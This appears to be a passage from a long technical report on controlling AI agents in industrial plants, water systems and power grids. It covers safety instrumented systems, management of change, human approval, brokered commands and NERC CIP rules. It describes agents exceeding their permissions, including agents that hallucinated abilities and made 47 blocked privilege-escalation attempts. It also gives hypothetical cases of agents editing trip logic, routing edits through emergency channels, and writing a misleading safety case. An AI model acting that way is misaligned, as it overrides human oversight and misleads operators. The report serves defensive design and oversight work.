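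Staff knew the gauge was unreliable because it had stuck 14 times in just over three months. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the switch was also often out of order, and each device's failures made the depot depend more on the other. Supervisors also used the alarms to control routine filling and sometimes let the petrol rise past the alarm levels. Operators could develop the same habit with an agent, letting it run closer to the limits because they expect the SIS to catch its mistakes.

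UKOPA (2008), a draft by British pipeline operators, records a recommendation made after the Buncefield fire that tanks have automatic overfill protection physically and electrically separate from the level gauge. The tank at Buncefield already had a switch that did not rely on the gauge, so separate protection also has to be maintained. HSE recommends testing periodically for hidden faults and controlling who can access software functions.

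In 2017, a refinery's SIS was vulnerable because intruders could alter it. Hart Energy reports that the British government said the refinery was in Saudi Arabia. According to an indictment described in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the intruders installed malware known as Triton on the SIS. They allegedly designed it to stop the SIS from protecting the refinery while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the SIS shut the refinery down twice. Prosecutors have not proved these allegations in court.

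The shutdowns alerted the operators to the problem. If the malware had worked as the indictment says its designers intended, the safety instrumented system's (SIS's) probability of failure on demand could have been close to 1, and the operators might not have known until the next test or upset. An agent that unknowingly loaded a faulty edit into an SIS could leave the plant in the same condition. A relief valve would still open, because it has no software for an intruder or an agent to alter.

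### Harm that a SIS does not detect

A safety instrumented system monitors a few measurements and acts when one of them passes a limit. An agent can do a lot of harm while all of those measurements stay within their limits. For example, it might save electricity by letting a pipeline's pressure swing up and down all day, always below the trip point. Each swing stretches the steel a little, and repeated swings can make a small crack grow until the pipe fails at an ordinary pressure. A limit on the number and size of the swings would help, but engineers would have to add it separately.

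Sometimes the SIS itself causes the loss. In the pipeline example, an agent that causes 12 upsets a year also causes about 12 emergency shutdowns. If the pumps supply a town, each shutdown protects the pipes but cuts off the town's water. IEC requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips, but that limit does not cover these trips, which would be responses to real upsets. An SIS normally keeps the process shut down until someone resets it. A person should keep control of the reset, because an agent that could reset the SIS might restart the pumps against the same closed valve.

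If an agent sets the chlorine dose at a water treatment works too low, the water may no longer be safe to drink, even though the pumps run as usual, the tanks stay full and the pressure is normal. A mechanical stop that prevents an overdose does not prevent an underdose. The works also needs an instrument that measures chlorine in the finished water and a plan for responding to low readings, since shutting off the supply also affects hospitals and fire hydrants.

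On a power grid, the harm may appear far from the equipment that caused it, as it did in the August 2003 blackout. Agents at hundreds of factories could respond to the same electricity price by switching off large machines in the same minute. Each factory would stay within its own limits, so no SIS would trip, but the grid would suddenly have far more generation than demand. Someone who can see the whole grid has to limit how much load the agents may switch at once.

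## Reviewing changes to control logic

Safety layers protect a plant only as long as they match the design that engineers analysed and tested. If an agent edits a trip or the control logic beneath it, the layers may no longer match that design. Process plants already control such edits through management of change, a procedure that requires formal review and approval before anyone alters equipment, procedures or control logic.

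### Flixborough and the rules that followed

In March 1974, staff at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in England, found that the fifth in a row of reactors had cracked and was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They removed it and ran a bypass pipe from the fourth reactor to the sixth so that production could continue. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, nobody made a drawing of the pipe, pressure-tested it, or did calculations for its bent shape or its flexible joints. It ruptured during a start-up on 1 June, possibly after a fire on a nearby pipe, and the explosion killed 28 workers.

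The crack came from an earlier change that nobody had reviewed. Mundy explains in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water cracked the steel. He doubts that a review would have caught this without both a chemist and a corrosion specialist.

The official inquiry, as quoted by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that modifications meet the same standards as the original plant. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* now require management of change at major-hazard sites in Britain.

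The American rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, published in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It covers sites that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. A pumping station that only moves drinking water would fall outside it. Paragraph (l) requires written procedures for managing changes to "process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures". Together with related paragraphs, it leads to a review like this:

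1. Technical basis. The proposer explains the reason for the change, why it should work and how long it will last.
2. Hazard review. Reviewers work out how the change affects safety and health. For a complex change they may use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen with, for example, more flow, less flow or none.
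3. Authorisation. The people named in the company's procedure approve or reject the change.
4. Training. Operators and maintenance workers whose jobs are affected learn about the change before the equipment starts up.
5. Pre-startup check. If the change is significant enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information, a further review confirms that the equipment matches the design and that the procedures are ready.
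6. Updated documents. Engineers correct the drawings, limits and operating procedures.

### Replacement in kind

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that satisfies the design specification. If a pressure transmitter fails, a technician can fit another of the same type without a review. A transmitter with a different range counts as a change, even if it fits the same bracket. A 12-milliamp signal means 5 bar from a transmitter with a range of 0 to 10 bar, but 8 bar from one with a range of 0 to 16 bar.

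Restoring an identical program from a backup is like replacing a transmitter with an identical one. A rewritten program is harder to classify. Like the pump program without brackets, it might meet an incomplete specification and still fail to respond to an overload. The safety of the exemption therefore depends on how complete the specification is.

IEC 61511 sets requirements for changes to a safety instrumented system (SIS). The American version of the standard, quoted in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, exempts like-for-like replacements. According to *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, by the automation vendor ABB, engineers have to assess the impact of any other change, however minor it looks, and a competent person independent of the assessors has to approve the result. The paper gives the example of new colours on an operator's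 screen, which might slow the response to an alarm that the risk calculation relies on. If a change could affect safety, the engineers return to the earliest design stage it affects and work forward from there.

### What counts as a change when an agent is involved

OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* explains how the US workplace-safety regulator interprets its rule. Neither paragraph (l) nor the guidance on it mentions language models, so how they apply to some of these cases has to be inferred from the wording.

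| Case | Most reasonable reading | Does OSHA's text settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A setpoint moves inside its approved range | Normal operation | Yes, in the guidance |
| A new alarm limit | A change | Yes, in the guidance |
| Edited control logic | A change | Yes, in the guidance |
| A new prompt | A change if the agent can affect the process | No |
| A new tool permission | A change if it adds write access | No |
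| A vendor's silent model update | A change, unless the new version meets a testable specification | No |

OSHA expects operators to have flexibility within established limits and requires a review for operation outside them, not within them. An agent that moves a temperature from 80 to 82°C in an approved range of 75 to 90°C therefore doesn't trigger a review. But giving the agent that job is a change that requires one, because it alters both the technology and the operating procedure. The rule also requires plants to assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", a term that would not normally describe an agent.

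Changes to alarm limits and control logic are easy to classify because OSHA lists "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks" among changes to equipment. For a minor, well-understood change, it accepts a checklist reviewed by an authorised person.

A prompt could count as a procedure. For example, it might include an instruction to cut the feed by 10 per cent if the level rises while the outlet is closed. In an operator's manual, the same instruction would be part of an operating procedure, and rewording it would require a review. Even if a company objected that the review rule covers only instructions for employees, an edit to the prompt would also resemble a program revision, because the prompt helps determine what the software does. The case for review is much weaker for an agent that only summarises shift logs.

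A new write permission lets the agent affect equipment it could not affect before. The hazard study will not have covered that possibility, which is a good reason to treat the permission as a change in technology even though the wiring and the PLC's program are unchanged. New read access usually matters less, but it can change the decisions of an agent that already has write access.

A vendor can argue that an updated model is a replacement in kind because it has the same name and accepts the same requests. That argument holds if the plant's specification names only the product. If the specification requires the model to choose an acceptable action in 490 of 500 recorded situations, someone has to run that test to find out whether the new version meets it. If the plant has no specification for the model, there is nothing to check the new version against.

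The rule requires a review before any change, so a plant that treats model updates as changes cannot comply if it learns of an update only after it takes effect. The plant needs a contract that fixes the version, or its own copy of the model. Vendors eventually withdraw old versions, which gives the plant a deadline for reviewing the next one.

Some regulators have begun to comment on AI, though in general terms. In *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), Norway's petroleum-safety regulator, Havtil, told operators that its existing rules are technology-neutral and apply equally to AI, but the statement does not specify which prompts or updates to review. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* reports worrying examples, especially where the developers knew too little about major accidents. Havtil staff members Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) call for risk management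 throughout an AI system's life and include maintenance among the uncertainties, which would naturally cover model updates.

Industry bodies could be more specific. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* already includes software and control systems in the scope of management of change. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry organisation, approved an update of its main guidelines in 2025 (CCPS, 2026). The new edition would be a good place to cover model versions.

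HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* notes that most companies write their own procedures for modifications. A plant can list prompts, tool permissions and model versions in its procedure, next to PLC programs, to make clear that the procedure covers them. North American grid-security standards already require similar records of software versions.

### A longer delay on a high-level trip

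Consider a pressurized vessel that separates gas from a flammable liquid. If the vessel overfills, liquid flows down the gas line and can wreck a compressor. To prevent this, an SIS closes the inlet valve when the level stays above 90 per cent for 2 seconds. The trip has shut the plant down six times in a year. An agent finds that the level fell again within 10 seconds each time, concludes that the liquid was only sloshing, and proposes a 15-second delay. (All the figures are illustrative.)

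A reviewer should first check whether those shutdowns were false alarms. The inlet valve was already closing when the level fell, so the agent's data cannot show whether the level would have fallen if the valve had stayed open. Readings from a second level sensor and the flows in and out of the vessel would help.

*Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes a refinery heater whose safety function was designed to act about once in 30 years but tripped the heater five times in five years. A fuel-gas filter kept clogging because the company had cut costs by servicing it once a year instead of every quarter. At the actual trip rate, the calculated requirement was SIL 3 instead of SIL 1. A longer trip delay might have reduced shutdowns, but it would not have fixed the clogged filter.

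Next, the reviewer has to check how long the trip can wait. If *V* is the space left above the trip level and *Q* is the rate at which liquid accumulates, the longest possible delay is

$$t_{max} = \frac{V}{Q} - t_{sensor} - t_{valve}$$

Suppose a vessel has 2 cubic metres of space left, the sensor takes 3 seconds to respond and the valve takes 12 seconds to close. At the normal inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second, with the outlet blocked, the space fills in 40 seconds. That allows a delay of up to 25 seconds, so the agent's proposed delay of 15 seconds is safe at this inflow. But the agent's data came from a year in which an upstream control valve never stuck fully open. If that valve sticks, the inflow rises to 0.08 cubic metres a second and the longest safe delay falls to 10 seconds. A 15-second delay would then let in up to 2.4 cubic metres, which is more than the vessel can hold.

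The proposal therefore reopens the HAZOP entry for high level in this vessel. HSE warns that a change can affect distant parts of a plant, so the reviewer should also check the study for the compressor. If the six trips were real demands, the plant must also recalculate the SIL, even if it rejects the longer delay. Grone quotes a clause in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 that requires plants to monitor the causes of both real demands and false trips.

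The reviewer should also ask for alternatives. Mundy criticises Flixborough's managers for choosing the bypass before they understood the crack or had fully assessed their options. Here, engineers could shield the sensor from sloshing, or install three sensors and set the trip to require two of them to agree. Neither change would use up the time available to close the valve.

The team might settle on a 5-second delay, which leaves 0.4 cubic metres to spare in the worst case. An independent reviewer would then approve the change, and engineers would update the specification and the trip test procedure. Before start-up, technicians would simulate a high level and measure the time from then until the valve closed. Operators would also need to know that the trip now acts 3 seconds later.

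### Hundreds of proposals a day

A review like that can take days, while an agent could propose hundreds of edits in a single day. If it made 200 proposals a day and each took six staff-hours to review, the plant would need 150 full-time reviewers. Even a ten-minute checklist for each would take 33 staff-hours a day. Mundy warns that people may try to bypass an inefficient process, and a queue this long would give them a strong reason to.

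Agents could do some of the paperwork by finding the relevant HAZOP entry, marking up drawings and listing the procedures that need new wording. They could also track temporary changes that have passed their end date, which OSHA says have caused a number of catastrophes. But if the agent that proposed the 15-second delay also wrote the safety case, it would probably use the normal inflow there too.

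A plant can reduce the review queue by approving an envelope, a range of settings within which the agent can make changes without a review each time. This fits OSHA's distinction between operating inside established limits and going outside them. Envelopes are hard to review because settings interact. Ten setpoints, each at its upper or lower limit, give 1,024 combinations, and the worst case may lie between the limits. The envelope should therefore cover few variables and limit how quickly they can change. The plant must also review it again when the equipment changes. An envelope can include a timer setting in ordinary control logic, but it cannot cover an agent that rewrites the logic, because the possible programs don't form a range.

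The plant could instead collect the edits to its logic, run automated tests on them and review those that pass together once a month. Reviewers would then see how the edits affect one another, which they would miss if they approved each one separately. But a batch of 50 edits contains 1,225 pairs that might interact, and the cause of any problem after installation is harder to find. Urgent safety fixes would also need a separate route. Mundy describes a streamlined process for emergencies, followed by a full assessment at the first opportunity. Only qualified staff should be able to invoke such a process, or an agent could send every edit through it.

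A change that passes its tests still needs authorisation. Paragraph (l) requires the plant's procedures to address authorisation but does not explicitly require a person to give it. OSHA's guidance describes an authorised person handling minor changes and the operations, maintenance and safety departments approving complex ones. A company that let software approve an agent's edits would have to justify departing from that guidance.

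The strictest policy is to bar agents from changing logic at all. A key switch on the PLC makes this easy to enforce, and the ban has little downside where the logic rarely needs to change. It may not shorten the review queue, because engineers can copy an agent's suggestions and submit them under their own names. Limiting the number of open proposals would help, since the engineer or agent would have to choose the most useful ones.

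For most plants, it is probably sensible to use envelopes for setpoints, tested batches for ordinary logic, and a complete bar on agent changes to the SIS. The bar is worth keeping even if agents become much better at programming. In the high-level trip example, the agent could have programmed the new delay perfectly, and the vessel would still have overfilled when the upstream valve stuck open.

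## Human approval and limits on access

Management of change can cover an agent's permissions and the logic around it, but nobody can send every command through a formal review. The usual proposal is for an operator to approve each command before it takes effect. CISA and its partner agencies recommend a version of this in their joint guidance of 3 December 2025.

### What the joint guidance asks for

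The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false data. They give no error rates, so this is expert judgement. It is also hard to tell which decisions are safety decisions. Tripping a reactor clearly is one, but lowering a town's water pressure overnight affects safety only if a fire breaks out.

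For AI in OT more generally, they advise operators to:

- check first whether an established technology would do the job;
- test the system on separate equipment before connecting it to the plant;
- limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop;
- push data out to the AI system, in preference to giving it standing access into the OT network;
- set thresholds for performance and safety below which the plant returns to conventional automation;
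- log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from any user or machine;
- require vendors to describe their AI features, report any discovery that the AI can give bad advice, and let the operator switch features off.

The guidance is voluntary and does not forbid write access. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies ask for safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person intervenes. They urge caution with such systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The agencies also note that current international standards for AI mostly suit office systems, so a plant cannot rely on a product's certification alone.

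### Whether the operator can refuse

Human approval stops a wrong command only if the operator recognizes that it is wrong. The operator needs time, information that did not come from the agent, and the skill to overrule the agent.

Operators have the least time to check an agent's commands in emergencies, when checking matters most. Suppose an agent proposes 30 commands an hour during a storm, and an operator needs four minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take two hours for every hour of the storm. If the operator checks half, catching 90 per cent of the errors among them, and approves the rest unread, 55 per cent of the wrong commands get through.

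The operator would also have to handle alarms. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers, lists data overload and the growing mental load on operators among the existing problems of running a grid. An agent could reduce that load by sorting the alarms, but any requests for approval would add to it.

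An operator with plenty of time can still be misled if the agent is the only source of information. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers, describes a hypothetical case in which an operator sets a charging station's power limit on the advice of an AI assistant. The forecast behind the advice is wrong, the chargers overload the local line, and the area loses power. The operator is free to reject the advice, but his software does not use the live SCADA readings that could have warned him. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound of a machine.

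People also tend to rely on an automated aid even when better evidence is available, a habit known as automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed problems that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

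On the afternoon of the August 2003 blackout, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed shortly after 14:14. The inquiry found that control room operators did not realize this for more than an hour, although neighbouring grid companies telephoned about trouble on the lines. With no alarms on their screens, the operators believed the grid was in reasonable order. An agent that fails to mention a problem could reassure operators in the same way, and an approval step would not help because there would be no command to refuse.

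Overruling an agent also takes practice. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) warn that operators may lose the expertise to recognize a risky decision once AI does the work. The joint guidance contains the same warning. Neither document measures the loss, so it is unclear how fast it would happen. Utilities could slow it by running some shifts without the agent and rehearsing emergencies in a simulator.

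NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, before CAISO began testing agents in its control room. Stewart and colleagues recommend the paper for its account of common pitfalls. They also cite a NERC report for the observation that people often assume an AI system reasons as they do. NERC's May 2026 guideline, which does not replace the white paper, deals with large customers whose demand can change within seconds, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026).

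One response to the mismatch in reasoning is to have the system explain its actions. Stewart and colleagues suggest a short message, for example that the AI adjusted a voltage regulator because high load had pushed the voltage past a threshold. The operator can then check the voltage. But a language model can write an equally convincing explanation for a wrong command, and CISA and its partners say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology.

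Human approval is most useful when there are few decisions and enough time to consider each one. An engineer who receives one proposed overnight setpoint a day can check the demand forecast, call the fire service and reject the proposal without causing a crisis. As with CAISO's outage reviews, a plant could test this safeguard by mixing wrong proposals in with the real ones, though a trial on quiet afternoons would be weak evidence of how well engineers catch errors during a storm.

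### One-way data and brokered commands

A plant can also limit what the agent can send. The most restrictive arrangement is a read-only replica. Software inside the OT network copies selected readings to a database outside it, perhaps once a minute, and the agent queries the copy. If the link is a one-way hardware device, no command can travel back, whatever the agent or an intruder does. A read-only setting on a live connection is weaker, because someone can change the setting.

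The replica's readings are always slightly old, which matters little for planning maintenance but can be serious during a process upset. The exported data can also help an attacker. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information, which remain useful to an intruder for years.

An agent that has to change something needs a route back into the plant. The agencies discuss brokers mainly as a way to move data out without leaving a permanent opening, but a plant could handle commands in a similar way:

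1. The agent places a request in a buffer outside the OT network, such as "lower the setpoint to 58 psi".
2. A program inside the network, called a broker, collects the request. The agent cannot open a connection to the broker.
3. The broker applies range and rate limits like those in *Narrow and Deep*.
4. If the request passes, the broker writes the value and sends back a separate measurement of the result.

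The broker has to be simple enough to test thoroughly. The suppliers' working group describes an older version of this idea. Engineers could not fully verify the software in some very high-consequence control devices, so they surrounded each device with a small logic device that they could test completely. A broker for an agent would work on the same principle, and it would lose much of its value if it contained a second language model.

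Stewart and colleagues also want a rule-based check before execution, but they suggest that utilities could relax such checks as trust in the AI grows. A good record by the AI is a weak reason to relax them, because the checks matter most in rare conditions that the record may not include, and keeping them takes little effort.

### Sorting uses by consequence

A utility can limit some agents less strictly than others. Stewart and colleagues rate uses of AI by the possible consequences of an attack or a corrupted model, including the size and length of an outage, injuries, damaged equipment and cost. Predictive maintenance falls in the lowest band, fault location in a moderate-to-high one, and autonomous real-time control of the grid in the highest.

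They also rate how much a utility would lose by not using AI. The loss is high for fault detection, because repairs could take longer and a fallen line could go unnoticed. It is only moderate for autonomous control and low for predictive maintenance. By these ratings, a utility loses the most by refusing help with fault detection, which an agent can provide without write access.

The ratings are the judgement of four researchers and cover many kinds of AI. They are also based on deliberate attacks, so a use that rates well could still suffer from ordinary mistakes. Stewart and colleagues caution that a use with moderate consequences at one utility may have severe ones at another.

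The suppliers' working group, hosted by a cybersecurity alliance of the International Society of Automation (ISA), sorts uses by the criticality of the equipment and by the type of AI:

| Criticality of the equipment | Generative AI, including language models | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as systems whose failure could black out a region | Guides the operator, who makes every decision | May act by itself |
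| Medium | Suggests specific actions, and the operator chooses | May act by itself |
| Lowest | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

The group draws its "bright line" between the top two rows. But the operator still decides in the middle row, so a language model's permissions change between medium and low criticality instead. The group calls the person who decides a "command broker". Unlike the software broker above, a person can weigh circumstances that nobody programmed for.

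The group separates the columns by determinism, arguing that engineers can test much of machine learning for predictable behaviour but can't test generative AI that way. That is a fair reason to be stricter with language models, but it doesn't justify giving so much freedom to conventional machine learning, which produced the wrong forecast in the group's own charging-station story. Most participants worked for suppliers such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, which have a commercial interest in where the group draws the line between the two kinds of AI. NERC and Idaho National Laboratory also had people in the group, and the briefing states that it is not an official ISA position.

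The two documents disagree about whether an agent should be given more autonomy if it performs well. Stewart and colleagues would run the AI alongside operators for some months without anyone acting on its advice, then let it act with human approval, and finally automate specific functions once it had met a target, such as being right 99 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, an agent that makes a decision every 15 minutes would still be wrong about once a day.

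The bright-line criteria would never allow a language model to act alone on the most critical equipment, however good its record. That rule is better for emergencies, which are too rare for a model to build up a convincing record. The gradual approach makes more sense for small setpoint changes, where a plant can collect thousands of results and a broker limits each error, but the target should be much stricter than 99 per cent.

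### Eight months in a cloud network

The largest documented trial of strict access limits comes from computer networking. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) describes more than 20 agents that helped run a major cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres. The six researchers all work at Microsoft and reported the figures themselves.

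Each agent had its own identity but acted on behalf of a named person. Its permissions were those that the person, the agent's role and the circumstances all allowed:

$$P = P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{role}} \cap P_{\text{circumstances}}$$

An agent with its own read-only role can investigate an alarm for an engineer but cannot edit PLC programs, even if the engineer can. An assistant that inherited the engineer's access could edit them. In an industrial plant, a gateway would often have to enforce this limit, because older protocols such as Modbus do not identify who sent a command.

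Software checked every request at five levels: access to the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values supplied, and the circumstances. For example, a role might allow an action only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices. The software blocked any request that failed one of these checks.

The agents could read data from network devices but not change them. When an agent identified a repair, it passed the work to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers had written, reviewed and tested. The agents also could not start the multi-person approval process for high-risk changes, no matter how good their record was.

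Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised writes, and the software detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. They report that the agents resolved more than 1,400 tasks autonomously, which seems to correspond to 1,474 playbook runs. They also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set because they hallucinated abilities, which is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model.

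This result is weaker evidence that agents can be trusted with write access. The agents could not write directly to the devices, so the zero mainly measures how well the permission software worked. Malik and colleagues do not report how often an agent chose the wrong playbook, or a suitable playbook for the wrong device.

Under strict limits, the software also wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations, which would mean one or two refusals a day if that rate applies to the agents' 450 daily operations. In a plant, one of these could be an urgent command, so operators need a way to act without the agent. Each agent's access also depended on a named person being logged in, which could leave the agent without access when something failed at night.

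### When an authorised command is wrong

Permission software checks who is making a request and whether the rules allow it. It usually has much less information about whether the action suits the plant's current state.

Suppose a water company has four storage tanks and a tested playbook for draining any one of them for cleaning. An agent may run the playbook with a supervisor's approval. Tank 3 is due for cleaning, but someone swapped the labels of two level sensors after a repair, so the agent's data show tank 4 as nearly empty and tank 3 as full. The agent proposes cleaning tank 4 first because that would waste less water. The supervisor sees the same levels on the screen and approves. The playbook then drains tank 4, which is actually the fullest, even though the agent had the required approval.

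Tighter permissions would not have prevented this, because the company has good reasons to drain tank 4 on other days. Malik and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their system, which compares the text of each value with a permitted pattern. This kind of check can confirm that "tank 4" is a valid name, but it cannot account for how much water the town will need tonight.

Read-only agents can contribute to such errors too. If a read-only agent summarizes the tank levels and another agent uses the summary to choose a playbook, a mistake in the summary can lead to a drained tank. Malik and colleagues say that their rules, which apply to each agent separately, do not fully address this.

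The company could build checks into the playbook. Before opening the drain valve, the playbook could compare the reported level with a pressure gauge at the base of the tank and confirm that the other three tanks hold enough for the night. It could also open the valve slightly at first and check that the expected level starts to fall. With the labels swapped, the wrong level would fall, and the playbook could close the valve after a few hundred litres had drained.

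## Security rules for power grids, pipelines and water systems

Microsoft chose to keep its network agents read-only. A company that runs a large part of the North American power grid has less choice, because the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards already govern who and what can reach its control systems. NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, where a violation can cost a utility more than $1 million a day.

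NERC drafted nearly all of the standards before generative AI became common, and they don't mention it. FERC describes them as results-based, meaning that they specify what a utility must achieve and let the utility choose the technology. How they apply to an agent is therefore a matter of interpretation.

### Which systems the rules cover

CIP applies to BES Cyber Systems. The BES, or bulk electric system, is broadly the transmission equipment at 100 kilovolts or more and the larger power stations. A computer belongs to a BES Cyber System if its failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, adversely affect equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. The 15 minutes start when the computer acts wrongly or fails to act, so a computer still meets the test if malware on it waits six months before opening a breaker. A utility cannot exclude a computer on the grounds that the grid has a spare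 for the equipment that the computer controls.

An agent that can open a breaker meets the 15-minute test because it can affect the grid within seconds. CAISO's Genie, which reviews outages planned for the next day, probably does not. An agent that sorts live alarms for an operator is harder to classify. Tom Alrich, who writes about the CIP standards, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that advice to an authorised operator falls outside CIP, because the language model itself has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. But NERC's guidance on classification covers systems that keep operators aware of the grid's condition. If operators rely on an agent to tell them which lines are overloaded, a wrong answer could do harm within 15 minutes.

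The utility then rates each system as high, medium or low impact. Systems at the largest control centres are high impact. Medium impact systems include those at 500-kilovolt substations and smaller control centres, and all others that meet the test are low impact. Most of the detailed requirements apply only to high and medium impact systems.

The utility has to define an electronic security perimeter, a network boundary around those systems. Traffic may cross it only at identified points, where the utility permits specific connections, records the reason for each and blocks everything else.

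### A cloud-hosted agent in a transmission control centre

Suppose a utility wants an agent to switch transmission lines. Its language model runs on a cloud provider's servers and sends commands to the SCADA system in a control centre rated medium or high impact.

Because the agent could open the wrong breaker within seconds, the servers that run it would probably count as part of a BES Cyber System. The current standards assume that such a system consists of particular physical devices, so the utility would have to identify the servers, place them inside a perimeter and control who can enter the building. A cloud provider, however, moves work among thousands of machines that many customers share. No CIP requirement forbids this, but the utility would struggle to show an auditor which machines ran the agent on a given day.

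*FERC and the Office of Electric Reliability Priorities and Current Focus Areas* (Ramlatchan, 2026), a slide deck that includes lessons from FERC's 2025 audits, tells utilities to understand the CIP standards' limitations before running high or medium impact systems in the cloud. Low impact systems can use cloud services. The slides also note that a utility remains responsible for compliance when it relies on a third party, so it could not pass that responsibility to an AI vendor.

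Under CIP-004, the standard for personnel and access, a utility must confirm a person's identity, check seven years of their criminal history, train them and establish that they need electronic access before granting it. At least every 15 months, the utility must verify that each account has only the necessary privileges. A utility can give an agent an account and review that account's privileges, but an agent has no criminal history to check, and CIP-004 does not address software that makes its own decisions.

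The people who can alter the agent are a bigger obstacle. An engineer at the cloud provider or the AI company with that ability may in effect have access to the control centre, so the utility would need evidence that someone had vetted that engineer. When NERC's drafting team for cloud rules discussed the same problem, it favoured exempting provider staff whom the utility had not authorised and leaving some of CIP-004's requirements to contracts, according to NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025).

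According to Alrich, some people in the industry have suggested expanding CIP to treat agents like cleared staff. He objects that nobody can fully audit a language model or guarantee that its supplier has fixed a fault. He also wants complete certainty that an agent will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line, but the grid's protective relays don't offer that certainty either. A better objection is that a background check assesses whether a person is trustworthy, which doesn't help predict how a language model will respond to confusing alarms.

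**Perimeter and remote access (CIP-005).** The agent's connection would need a specific firewall rule and a recorded reason, which the utility could provide. It is less clear whether the rules for remote logins would apply. A person connecting from outside has to use multi-factor authentication and go through an intermediate computer, so that their own machine never reaches the control system directly. But the current definition of remote access covers only access that a person initiates and excludes communication between systems. An engineer who asks the agent to open a breaker has arguably initiated the access, but no person has if an alarm triggers the agent. A more autonomous agent could therefore face fewer login requirements than a supervised one. FERC approved a revised definition in March 2026, so utilities will need to reconsider whether the rules apply when it takes effect.

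CIP-005 also requires a utility to be able to detect and cut a vendor's active connections, including those between systems. If the AI company operates the agent, the utility must therefore be able to disconnect the agent.

**Configuration (CIP-010).** The utility must keep a baseline that records each system's operating system, software versions, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise changes to the baseline and check that they do not weaken security. If the baseline includes the language model's version, an overnight update by the provider is an unauthorised change, and evidence of compliance is hard to produce. If the baseline includes only the program that calls the model, the same update leaves it unchanged, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns, and CIP-010 does not address the update.

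A reworded prompt could also fall outside the baseline. Even when an update triggers a check, CIP-010 requires assessing whether the change affects security controls, not whether the agent now chooses worse actions. A process-safety review would cover the agent's choices.

**Supply chain (CIP-013).** The utility needs a plan for managing the risks of what it buys, including how vendors report security incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities and let the utility verify that software is genuine. An AI vendor could agree to all of this, but it might not consider it a vulnerability if its language model sometimes confuses two substations with similar names. CIP-013 does not address errors of judgement. The standard will probably change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025) reports that FERC gave NERC 18 months from September 2025 to address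 gaps in the supply-chain rules.

**Protected information (CIP-011).** Utilities must protect information that could help someone attack a BES Cyber System, such as network diagrams and security settings. They may store it in the cloud. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that a revision of CIP-004, in effect since January 2024, removed wording that had unintentionally prevented this. A utility can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but a hosted language model normally has to process readable text. The utility would therefore need evidence of who at the provider can read the agent's prompts and logs and how long the provider keeps them.

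### The same agent on the utility's own servers

If the utility downloads a model with published weights and runs it on two servers inside the perimeter, those servers still count as part of a BES Cyber System, but the utility knows where they are and who can enter the room. It can check that the model file is genuine, record the version and decide when to replace it.

| Standard | Agent in the cloud | Agent on local servers |
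|---|---|---|
| CIP-004, access and personnel | Silent on the agent; evidence about the provider's staff is hard to produce | Silent on the agent; the utility vets its own staff and any vendor staff with access |
| CIP-005, perimeter | Allows a controlled connection; unclear whether the rules for remote logins apply | The agent is already inside, so the remote-access rules matter only if someone connects from outside |
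| CIP-010, configuration | Evidence is hard to produce, or the rule is silent, depending on what the baseline lists | The utility can fix the model's version; silent on the quality of its decisions |
| CIP-013, supply chain | Allows the purchase with a plan; silent on errors of judgement | The same |
| CIP-011, protected information | Allows it; evidence about prompts and logs is hard to produce | The data can stay on site |

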